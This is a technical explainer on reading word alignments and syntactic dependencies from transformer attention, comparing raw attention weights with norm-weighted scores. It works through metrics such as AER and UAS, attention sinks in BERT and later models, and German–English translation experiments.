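# Word alignments and syntactic dependencies from attention: norm-weighted scores compared with raw weights

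## Attention weights, vector norms, and how alignments and dependencies are scored

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector for each token and updates that vector by mixing in information from other tokens, an operation called attention. For each token being updated, the attention weights determine how much every token counts in the mix, and they sum to 1. Researchers have used these weights as evidence of what a model has learned about language. For example, if an English word's largest attention weight is on its German counterpart, a translation model has apparently learned which words correspond, and if a noun's largest weight is on its verb, a language model has apparently learned some grammar.

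Attention adds together token vectors scaled by their weights, but the weights don't account for the vectors' lengths. A token with a large weight therefore adds very little if its vector is very short. Norm weighting corrects for this by multiplying the weight by the vector's length. Two kinds of human annotation can be used to test whether the correction helps. Word alignments link the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and syntactic dependencies link each word to the word that governs it in the sentence's grammar.

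*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, noted that some of the model's attention heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. Researchers measured this in 2018 and 2019. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight determines how much one word counts in the next representation of another. It found heads in the language model BERT whose weights picked out particular grammatical relations. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) also found such heads, but none that parsed whole sentences well.

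Results were worse for translation. Older recurrent models with a single attention layer had given plausible alignments, but Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, found that attention could almost fail to capture alignment in models with several such layers. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, also attributed the difficulty to the many layers and heads, and added a component to the model to get around it. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the models do learn alignments but that people had been using the wrong method to read them. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, gave a more specific explanation, which also applies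 to the grammar studies. They argued that the weight is only one of two factors in what attention outputs, and that earlier studies had ignored the other.

### What an attention head adds up

Attention happens in units called heads. Take one head that is about to update the vector $\tilde{y}_i$ and can read from the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It multiplies $\tilde{y}_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies each $x_j$ by two other learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v(x_j)$. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match. A softmax then turns the matches into positive shares that sum to 1:

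$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d'})}$$

Here $d'$ is the key's dimension. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d'}$ because dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and large inputs make the softmax's gradients nearly vanish. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij}$.

A model stacks layers, and each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. BERT was trained on English text, mostly to predict masked words. It uses self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same text. That text includes the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each passage. A translation model has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates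 the target sentence. Both use self-attention, but the decoder also has heads that take their queries from the decoder and their keys and values from the encoder. Researchers look for word alignments in these heads because they connect each target position to the source sentence.

What the head does with its weights takes one more step. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Giving each head its own slice of that matrix, $W_O$, and adding up the results comes to the same thing. One head's output is then

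$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v(x_j)\Big) W_O, \qquad v(x) = xW_V + b_V .$$

Matrix multiplication is linear, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum, and Kobayashi and colleagues write the same output as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O .$$

The second form describes the same computation but shows each token's contribution. Token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the head's output is the sum of those vectors. The queries and keys determine $\alpha_{ij}$, so the weight does not reflect the separate learned matrices used to compute $f(x_j)$.

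The weighted norm is the Euclidean length of the contribution, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Since $\alpha_{ij}$ is positive, this equals $\alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.3, while their transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 2. The weighted norms are 0.3 and 0.6, so B contributes twice as much as A despite having half the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, large weights on short vectors occur mainly at special tokens and punctuation.

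The norm-based score for a whole layer is the length of the sum of a token's contributions from all heads, $\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\|$, so contributions pointing in opposite directions cancel. The comparable score from raw weights is $\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}$, whose terms cannot cancel because they are never negative. The norm-based score omits the bias vector that the layer adds at the end, because that vector does not depend on the tokens.

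The weighted norm $\|\alpha f(x)\|$ also doesn't account for the rest of the transformer layer, which adds the input vector back to the attention output, normalises the result and passes it through a further network. It doesn't measure direction either, so a token can score highly even if its vector partly cancels the others in the sum. The score measures exactly how large a vector each token adds to the attention output, but any claim beyond that needs outside evidence, such as agreement with human annotators.

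### Word alignments and the alignment error rate

Word alignment is older than neural translation, and people still use it. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, uses automatic aligners to find how a technical term was translated in a document, with a language model as a fallback for doubtful cases. A manual check of 100 of its alignments found four errors.

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of pairs $(j, i)$, each linking source position $j$ to target position $i$. A word can have several links or none. They also warn that "correspondence" between words is subjective. Idioms and free translations have no clean word-for-word match, and an article or preposition in one language may have no counterpart in the other. They therefore asked annotators to mark unambiguous links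 as sure and ambiguous ones as possible. With two annotators, the final set of sure links $S$ contains only the links that both marked as sure. The final set of possible links $P$ contains every link that either marked as sure or possible, so it includes all of $S$.

If $A$ is the set of links that a system proposes, recall is the share of sure links it found, $|A \cap S| / |S|$, and precision is the share of its own links that are at least possible, $|A \cap P| / |A|$. A system therefore loses recall only by missing a sure link, and loses precision only by proposing a link that no annotator allowed. The alignment error rate (AER) combines the two, and lower is better:

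$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

An invented pair shows the arithmetic. The German source is *Wir fahren nach Hause* and the English target is *We are going home*. Say the annotators agree on three sure links: *Wir–We*, *fahren–going* and *Hause–home*. They allow two more as possible, *fahren–are* and *nach–home*, which makes five links in $P$. A system proposes *Wir–We*, *fahren–are*, *nach–going* and *Hause–home*. Two of its four links are sure and three are at least possible, so

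$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{2 + 3}{4 + 3} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29,$$

or 29%, since papers usually report AER as a percentage. The one bad link, *nach–going*, costs the system twice: it is wrong in itself, and it takes the place of the sure link *fahren–going*. With that link corrected, the AER would be zero, even though the system never proposed *nach–home*.

*WSPAlign* (2023), a method for training word aligners, treats AER as a secondary measure because earlier work had found that it favours precision over recall. The more common F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AER equals 1 − F1 when annotators do not separate sure from possible links. Otherwise the two differ, though only slightly in the example above (1 − F1 is about 0.294 and AER about 0.286).

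Vilar, Popović and Ney (2006), in *AER*, raised a different worry, that better alignments need not give better translations. When they adapted alignments to one particular translation system, AER worsened from 20.8% to 26.4%, but the system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, improved from 18.2 to 19.4. They still defended AER as a measure of alignment quality itself, because people who inspect alignments find that low AER corresponds well to good links. This narrower use is the relevant one for comparing weights with norms.

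The same paper supplied the test data. Vilar and colleagues drew 508 German–English sentence pairs at random from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and aligned them by hand with both kinds of link. Kobayashi and colleagues scored their alignments against this set, and *SpeechAlign* (2023), a framework for evaluating alignments in speech translation, later built on it.

### Dependencies and attachment scores

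In a dependency analysis, every word except one, the root, is linked to exactly one governing word, and the link has a label such as "subject" or "determiner". Linguists call the governing word the head, but "governor" avoids confusion with attention heads, which are unrelated.

In *The cat chased mice*, the verb *chased* is the root. The last column of the table shows, in an invented result, which other word an attention head scores highest.

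| Word | Governor | Relation | Highest-scoring word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | determiner | cat |
| cat | chased | subject | The |
| chased | none | root | cat |
| mice | chased | object | chased |

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of links recovered with the correct direction. The picks for *The* and *mice* are their governors, but the pick for *cat* is not, so UAS is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The undirected version (UUAS) ignores direction. The pick for *chased* is *cat*, which recovers the subject link, so UUAS is 3 out of 3. For the same set of picks, UUAS can never be lower than UAS, so a UUAS from one paper is not directly comparable with a UAS from another.

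Clark and colleagues report the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) and test each attention head in both directions, once using the dependent's attention to predict its governor and once using the governor's attention to predict its dependent. The second direction is at a disadvantage because a governor may have several dependents but only one is predicted. Htut and colleagues ignore direction because the predicted links need not form a tree and may run in either direction between two words that are truly linked.

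Both papers also report accuracy for each relation. In the example, with direction counted, the head scores 100% on determiners and objects and 0% on subjects. Over a whole treebank (a corpus with hand-checked dependencies), such figures can reveal a head that is accurate on one relation and poor on the rest, which a single UAS would hide. These figures need a baseline because some relations are easy to guess from position. An English determiner often stands directly before its noun, so always guessing the next word to the right finds many determiner links without any knowledge of grammar. Both papers therefore compare each accuracy with that of the best fixed offset for the relation.

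### From scores to links

Alignment and dependency studies turn scores into links by the same rule: for each word, take the token with the highest score. With raw weights the choice for word $i$ is

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \alpha_{ij},$$

and with norm weighting it is

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| .$$

In a translation model, $i$ runs over target words and $j$ over source words. Kobayashi and colleagues feed the decoder the reference translation instead of its own output, because the gold links exist only for the reference. In BERT, both indices run over the same sentence. The rule has no threshold to tune and no trained parameters, so when two scores from the same model yield different links, the difference comes from the scores. The rule compares scores only within one row, for a fixed $i$, so it does not matter that weighted norms, unlike weights, do not sum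 to 1.

Picking one link per word is a crude way to build an alignment. In translation from German, each English word picks one German word, so several English words can link to the same German compound, as with Och and Ney's example *Zahnarzttermin*, "dentist's appointment". But the rule cannot link one English word to two German ones, so if annotators had marked both *nach–home* and *Hause–home* as sure, it would have missed at least one. One pick per word suits dependencies, because every word except the root has exactly one head. Htut and colleagues also tried extracting a whole tree at once, using the maximum spanning tree, which is the tree connecting all the words with the highest total weight.

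The studies differ in which tokens a word can select. Clark and colleagues ignore [CLS] and [SEP] when they look for the highest weight, and add that this makes little difference to accuracy for most heads. Htut and colleagues also exclude these markers. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the end-of-sentence token as a candidate and treat its selection as "no link". In the German example, if *home* had selected that token, the system would have had three links left, one of them sure and two at least possible, and its AER would have risen from 29% to 50%. A special token with an inflated weight can therefore make an alignment worse, whereas the two BERT studies exclude such tokens from selection. This difference matters for norm weighting because weights and norms diverge most for special tokens.

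Models split rare words into pieces, while annotators link whole words, so the weights for pieces must be combined into weights for words. Clark and colleagues, whose data had about 8% of words in pieces, sum the weights over the pieces of a word that receives attention and average them over the pieces of a word that gives it. Suppose *Hause* is split into two pieces with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and *nach* has 0.35. *Nach* has a higher weight than either piece of *Hause*, but *Hause* as a whole word has 0.5. Averaging on the giving side keeps each word's weights summing to 1. Htut and colleagues sum on both sides, which doubles every score in a two-piece word's row relative to averaging. The highest entry in the row stays the same, so the choice doesn't affect the highest-score rule. It can affect the spanning tree, which depends on comparisons between entries from different rows.

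Kobayashi and colleagues, following Li and colleagues, apply the sum-and-average procedure to both weights and weighted norms. Summing is exact for weights, so two pieces with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 together hold half of the total. Summing norms can overstate the contribution of a source word that the tokenizer has split, because the norm of the pieces' combined vector is smaller than the sum of their separate norms unless the pieces' vectors point in the same direction. In principle, this gives split words a small advantage over whole ones.

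## When norm weighting changes which token comes first

Norm weighting changes a predicted link only when it changes which token has the highest score. Suppose that, for word $i$, token $j$ has a larger attention weight than token $k$. After norm weighting, $k$ comes out ahead of $j$ if $\alpha_{ik}\|f(x_k)\| > \alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{\|f(x_k)\|}{\|f(x_j)\|} > \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} .$$

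The right-hand side is the ratio of $j$'s weight to $k$'s. If $j$ has three times the weight of $k$, then $k$ has the larger weighted norm only if its transformed vector is more than three times as long as $j$'s. If all transformed vectors in a head had the same length, weights and weighted norms would always give the same links.

In this invented example, a translation model aligns the English word *home* with a German sentence:

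| Source token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-of-sentence token | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| *Hause* | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| *nach* | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The end-of-sentence token has twice the attention weight of *Hause*, but the vector for *Hause* is four times as long, so *Hause* ranks first by weighted norm. *Nach* still ranks below the end-of-sentence token because its vector is only three times as long and its weight is one sixth as large. If choosing the end-of-sentence token counts as "no link", the raw weights leave *home* unaligned, while the weighted norms correctly align it with *Hause*.

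The softmax makes another version of the condition possible. If $s_{ij}$ is the match between query and key (the dot product divided by $\sqrt{d'}$), then $\alpha_{ij}$ is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij})$, and

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\| = \operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \big( s_{ij} + \log \|f(x_j)\| \big).$$

Norm weighting therefore raises or lowers each token's match score by an amount that doesn't depend on $i$. In the example, the end-of-sentence token's match score must exceed that of *Hause* by more than $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for the token to stay first, whichever English word is being aligned. Within a single head, only the attention weight carries information specific to a pair of words. The norm can correct a general bias towards or against a token, but it can't reveal a correspondence between two words that is absent from the weights.

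### How much the lengths vary in BERT

How often the condition holds depends on how unequal the vectors' lengths are. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in BERT-base in 2020, on 992 Wikipedia sequences averaging 122 tokens. For each of the 144 heads, they computed the coefficient of variation of $\|f(x)\|$ (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The average over heads was 0.22, so one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 0.78 to 1.22 times the mean. But in the head with the greatest spread, lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66, and even in the most uniform head, from 1.35 to 6.15.

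Most of this spread comes from the head's own matrices. The vectors that enter a head have fairly similar lengths, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, probably because the previous layer normalised them. The value and output matrices then stretch some directions more than others. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues inspected, the largest stretching factor was at least 1.8 times the smallest.

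The paper does not calculate a rule for ordinary words, but the average coefficient of variation gives a rough one. A token one standard deviation above the mean has a vector 1.22/0.78 ≈ 1.56 times as long as that of a token one standard deviation below. By the overtaking condition, this difference changes which token comes first only if the larger raw weight is less than about 1.6 times the smaller. It would reverse the order of tokens with weights of 0.30 and 0.20, but not 0.30 and 0.15. The spread among ordinary words may be somewhat smaller, because the coefficient covers all tokens, including special tokens with unusually short vectors. But two tokens from opposite tails of the distribution can differ enough in vector length to reverse a much larger gap in weight.

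The effect should also differ between heads. Clark and colleagues found that some heads, especially in BERT's lower layers, typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word. The highest weights in such heads can be close together, so differences in vector length can change which word comes first. If a head puts 90% of its attention on one word, any other word has at most 10% and would need a vector over nine times as long to rank above it.

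Lengths matter more if they vary systematically with the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore computed Spearman rank correlations between $\alpha$ and $\|f(x)\|$, separately for each kind of token that receives attention:

| Token receiving attention | Rank correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| commas and periods | −0.25 |
| all other tokens | −0.06 |

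For [SEP], large weights tend to go with short vectors, so the two factors partly cancel. For ordinary words there is almost no relationship.

The paper describes these correlations inconsistently. In the main text, they are between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector, as in the table. In Appendix D.2, they are between a token's average weight and its average weighted norm, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$. The appendix's version would be a much stronger result, because a negative correlation would mean that [SEP] tokens with more attention contribute less. However, the number of data points fits the main text. The paper lists 17,443,296 pairs for [CLS], which occurs once in each sequence. This equals 144 heads times 121,134 tokens, or one pair for every individual weight on [CLS]. The appendix's averages would give only one pair per head and sequence, or 142,848.

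Neither version alone shows that [SEP] loses first place. The correlation compares occurrences of [SEP] across rows, heads and layers, but the overtaking condition requires comparing [SEP] with other tokens in the same row. Kobayashi and colleagues give more direct evidence by averaging each layer's weights and weighted norms by token type. The special tokens and punctuation had remarkably large weights but generally small weighted norms.

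Among ordinary words, rarer ones tend to have longer vectors $f(x)$. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged $\|f(x)\|$ over all heads for each token and found a correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word. The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, periods and commas. The corresponding correlations for attention weights were only 0.06 and 0.28. When two ordinary words have similar weights, norm weighting therefore tends to favour the rarer one, for instance a noun over *the*.

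### Special tokens and the "no-op" reading

The large weights on [SEP] were a puzzle before anyone measured the norms. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], which would get about 1/64 under an even split because it occurs twice in 128 positions. They considered whether [SEP] collects a summary of its passage for other heads to use. If it did, its own attention should spread across the passage, but more than 90% went to itself and the other [SEP].

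Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't switch itself off when its function doesn't apply. For example, in one head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at predicting masked words. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small.

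This left open how a head could put most of its weight on a token and still output very little. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found at [SEP] supply the missing step. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a head with highly concentrated attention has no other way to do it. They study attention sinks, tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention from many positions. Suppose a sink $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no token's vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens together contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. Hence

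$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Suppose a sink gets 90% of the attention in a head whose output is at most 5% as long as the longest token vector. The sink's vector can then be at most (0.05 + 0.1)/0.9, or about 17%, as long as the longest one.

The same pattern occurs in much newer models. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), treats the small vectors of sink tokens as key observational evidence for the no-op theory. In the models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found the pattern in models that process both images and text. At the peak layer of each model with full attention, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention given to the image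 but contributed 3% to 16% of the output's norm.

Fesser and colleagues also describe "broadcast" sinks, which send the same substantial vector to many positions. In the image model DINOv2-G, they found no-op-like sinks concentrated in the early and middle layers, with vectors less than 0.2 times the baseline length, and broadcast-like sinks concentrated in deeper layers, with vectors of normal length. In pretrained image models, setting the vector of a no-op-like sink to zero had little effect on the final representations, whereas removing the contribution of a broadcast-like sink changed them. Norm weighting demotes no-op sinks but leaves a broadcast sink in first place. This is correct if the aim is to measure contribution, but the sink could still prevent a word alignment or dependency link from being found.

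A short vector can still affect a model's predictions. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) scaled down the first token's vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model in which that token is the sink. The model's predictions became steadily worse as the vectors shrank, whereas they should have changed little if the sink only absorbed spare attention. The authors attribute this to the vectors' directions. The sink's vector points slightly against the other tokens' vectors (average cosine about −0.2), while those vectors point slightly the same way as each other (about +0.2). They conclude that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens. "No-op" is therefore a doubtful description of the sink's role in the whole model, though it fairly describes the small output of some heads.

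Their score takes direction into account by projecting each token's contribution onto the head's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big).$$

A token that points against the output gets a negative score, whereas a weighted norm is never negative.

This score also gives a way to check how much of norm weighting's effect comes from special tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variance in $c_{ij}$ each combination of factors explains in Llama-3.1-8B, using a version of the score that projects onto the output of the whole layer:

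| Factors used | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 44.9% |
| Weight × relative length | 48.9% | 57.9% |
| Weight × cosine | 30.5% | 83.4% |

Adding length gives an improvement of 43 percentage points when the first token is included and only 13 when it isn't. Some improvement is expected, because length is part of the score by definition. Among the remaining tokens, direction matters much more than length. Norm weighting also raised the entropy of the scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the tokens, from 1.21 to 2.30 with the first token included. Without that token, the entropy barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.58. Llama-3.1-8B is a very different model from BERT, but the measurements on both suggest that norm weighting mainly corrects the scores of special tokens.

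The correction for ordinary tokens is small but useful. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens other than sinks to zero and measured the damage to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The damage should be greater when a score is better at identifying important tokens. Weighted norms identified them better than raw weights did, and adding direction gave the largest further improvement.

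In dependency tests that exclude [CLS] and [SEP], norm weighting can therefore correct the top-ranked token only when raw attention ranks punctuation first or gives competing words similar weights. It can correct more errors in alignment tests that keep the end-of-sentence token. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute their lower alignment error rates mainly to that token's short vectors.

### Why the heads are summed before taking the length

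The overtaking condition applies to one head at a time. For a whole layer, the score is the length of the sum of a token's contributions across heads, because the rest of the model receives only that sum.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the vectors have two dimensions:

| Token | Contribution from head 1 | Contribution from head 2 | Sum of the two lengths | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
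| A | (3, 0.2) | (−2.9, 0.2) | 5.91 | 0.41 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 1.90 |

B contributes more than four times as much as A to the layer's output, because the output contains only the vector (0.1, 0.4) from A. Adding the lengths would instead rank A far above B.

At the level of a layer, norm weighting therefore makes two corrections besides the one for short vectors. It accounts for cancellation between heads, as in the example, and it gives heads unequal influence. Summing raw weights counts every head equally, because the weights in each head add up to 1. With norms, a head whose attention falls mostly on short vectors hardly affects the total. If a layer gives better links with norms than with weights, any of these three corrections could be responsible.

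### The residual connection and layer normalization

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm-based score to the whole attention block. In BERT, the block also includes layer normalization and the residual connection, which adds the original vector $x_i$ back to the attention output.

Write $c_{ij} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$ for everything that the layer's heads add from token $j$ to position $i$. (From here on, $c_{ij}$ is this vector, not the projection score above.) After the residual connection, the vector at position $i$ is

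$$y = \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij} + (c_{ii} + x_i).$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $m(y)$ of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$, multiplies each dimension by a learned factor $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The standard deviation looks like an obstacle, because it depends on all the tokens together. But once the model has computed $y$, $s(y)$ is just a number, and every part of the sum can be divided by it. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the operation splits exactly:

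$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_{j \ne i} g(c_{ij}) + g(c_{ii} + x_i) + \beta, \qquad g(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. As before, the length of each term is the token's score, and the bias drops out.

Kobayashi and colleagues used this split to ask how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. Their context-mixing ratio takes the length of the summed contributions from all other tokens, and divides it by that length plus the length of the token's contribution to itself. They computed it for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type, on Wikipedia text:

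| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted norms and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted norms, residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Context contributes less than a fifth of a token's new vector when the whole block is included, although the weights alone imply that it contributes almost everything. The result is stable across random seeds, with an average of 17.5% over 25 BERT-base models, but individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. Context's share was higher (19% to 30%) in the middle and later layers for masked words, which the model has to guess from context.

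The ratio is low because the attention output is much shorter than the vector that the residual connection adds to it. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the value and output matrices, which in BERT-base shorten a random vector to an estimated 0.88 times its length on average, and to the fact that much of the attention goes to tokens with short vectors. Shortening by the matrices can't be the general explanation, because by the same estimate RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen vectors by a factor of 1.30, and its mixing ratio is even lower than BERT-base's.

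These ratios don't show that links read from attention are worthless, or that the residual connection must be included to get the right ones. The residual connection adds $x_i$ to $c_{ii}$, the token's contribution to itself, and leaves every $c_{ij}$ with $j \ne i$ unchanged. It can therefore change how a word ranks as a source for itself, but not the order of the other words. In a dependency test, a word can't be its own governor, so the pick stays the same. In a translation model, the vector added back after attention to the source sentence comes from the decoder, so the ranking of the source words doesn't change.

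Layer normalization can change the order, but only in two ways. The divisor $s(y)$ is the same for every token in the row and cancels out of any comparison. What remains is centring and the learned scaling:

- **Centring** removes the part of a contribution that is equal in all dimensions. A contribution of (2, 2, 2, 2) has length 4 and becomes zero, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has length 2 and stays as it is, so the shorter vector overtakes the longer one.
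- **Scaling** favours contributions in dimensions where $\gamma$ is large. If $\gamma$ is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), a contribution of (3, −3, 0, 0) shrinks from length 4.24 to 2.12 and falls behind (0, 0, 2, −2), which keeps its length of 2.83.

The mixing ratios show that normalization reduces the context's share a little further, from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base, but they don't measure how often norm weighting changes which word comes first.

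Some evidence on reordering comes from the second half of the layer, where a feed-forward network processes each position separately, followed by another residual connection and normalization. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores for all pairs of tokens before and after each component. It reports 1 minus the rank correlation, so 0 means no change in ranking. In BERT-base the average was 0.21 for the feed-forward network and 0.27 for the normalization after it. In GPT-2, where the normalization comes before the feed-forward network, the averages were 0.15 for the network and 0.38 for the normalization. These changes are sizeable, but they cover the whole table of scores. Normalization divides each row by a different number, which reorders scores from different rows but not scores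 within a row. The figures therefore don't show how many words would get a new highest-scoring partner.

The feed-forward figures also depend on how the network's output is divided among the tokens. The network is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split exactly into one part per token as attention's does. Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients, which divides a function's output among its inputs by following the gradient from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. The parts add up to the right total, but other divisions are possible.

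Even the attention output can be divided among tokens in more than one way. The 2020 paper includes the value bias $b_V$ in every token's transformed vector, whereas the 2023 paper treats it as a separate constant. Both give the same output, because the attention weights sum to 1 and the weighted biases therefore add up to the whole bias. But the lengths of the individual vectors differ. If a token's vector is close to zero with the bias included, it must be about as long as the transformed bias $b_V W_O$ when the bias is left out. A token could come first under one definition and not the other, so weighted norms from the two papers aren't strictly interchangeable.

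### Long vectors and correct links

None of these measurements uses human annotations, and a large contribution may carry information unrelated to translation or grammar, such as position or topic.

Norm weighting can also replace a correct link with a wrong one. In *The cat chased mice*, the governor of *The* is *cat*. Suppose a head gives *cat* a weight of 0.35 and *mice* a weight of 0.30, and the vector for *mice* is 1.3 times as long, perhaps because *mice* is the rarer word. With the length for *cat* set to 1, the weighted norms are 0.35 and 0.39, so the top-scoring word changes from *cat* to *mice*. The weighted norm measures contribution accurately here, since *mice* does contribute more, but the link is wrong. Whether such changes help more than they hurt depends on the model and the task.

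## Word alignments from a German–English translation model

Kobayashi and colleagues extracted word alignments from German–English translation models, once by attention weight and once by weighted norm, and compared both with alignments made by hand. At the best layer, the norms gave the lower error rate in every setting. But the researchers also changed the step of the translation process from which they took the attention, which is unrelated to vector lengths. In one of the two kinds of model, that change improved the alignments far more than norm weighting did, so a fair test of norm weighting has to hold the step fixed.

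### The models and the test

The main model is small, with six layers each in the encoder and decoder, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 dimensions. Kobayashi and colleagues trained it on Europarl to translate German into English. They took the settings from Ding and colleagues and the text preparation from Zenkel and colleagues, whose training set has 1.9 million sentence pairs. Words were split into subword units with byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring pieces. Kobayashi and colleagues used the last 1,000 training pairs as a development set and chose the version of the model with the best BLEU score on it. All results are averages over five random seeds. They then repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer, keeping the other settings the same.

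Vilar and colleagues drew the 508 test sentence pairs from the training part of Europarl, so the translation models may have been trained on some of them, though never on the gold links. Any advantage from this would apply to both weights and norms, because both scores come from the same models.

During the test, the decoder receives the reference translation (forced decoding). The end-of-sentence token remains a candidate for alignment, and choosing it counts as "no link". Kobayashi and colleagues think that earlier studies probably removed this token, and Zenkel and colleagues prevented their model from attending to it. Keeping it puts raw weights at a disadvantage, because in Kobayashi and colleagues' example sentences the raw weights tend to be large for this token while its weighted norms are small. The comparison doesn't include raw weights with the token removed, so ignoring the token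 might be enough to achieve some of the measured gain.

### Output-step and input-step reading

A decoder produces a translation one word at a time. At each step its input is the previous English word, and from this and everything before it, it predicts the next one. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with *ein Schüler*, which becomes *a student*:

| Step | Input to the decoder | Word to predict |
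|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | *a* |
| 2 | *a* | *student* |
| 3 | *student* | end-of-sentence token |

Each step produces one row of attention over the German tokens. The row from step 2 could be used to align *student*, which the decoder is predicting, or *a*, which it has just received. Output-step reading aligns a word by the row from the step that predicts it, so it uses step 2 for *student*. Input-step reading aligns a word by the row from one step later, when the word is the input, so it uses step 2 for *a*. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on German token $j$ while the model predicts English word $i$, the German token chosen for word $i$ is

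$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \alpha_{ij} \;\;\text{(output step)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \operatorname*{argmax}_j \; \alpha_{i+1,\,j} \;\;\text{(input step)}.$$

The same two options exist for weighted norms.

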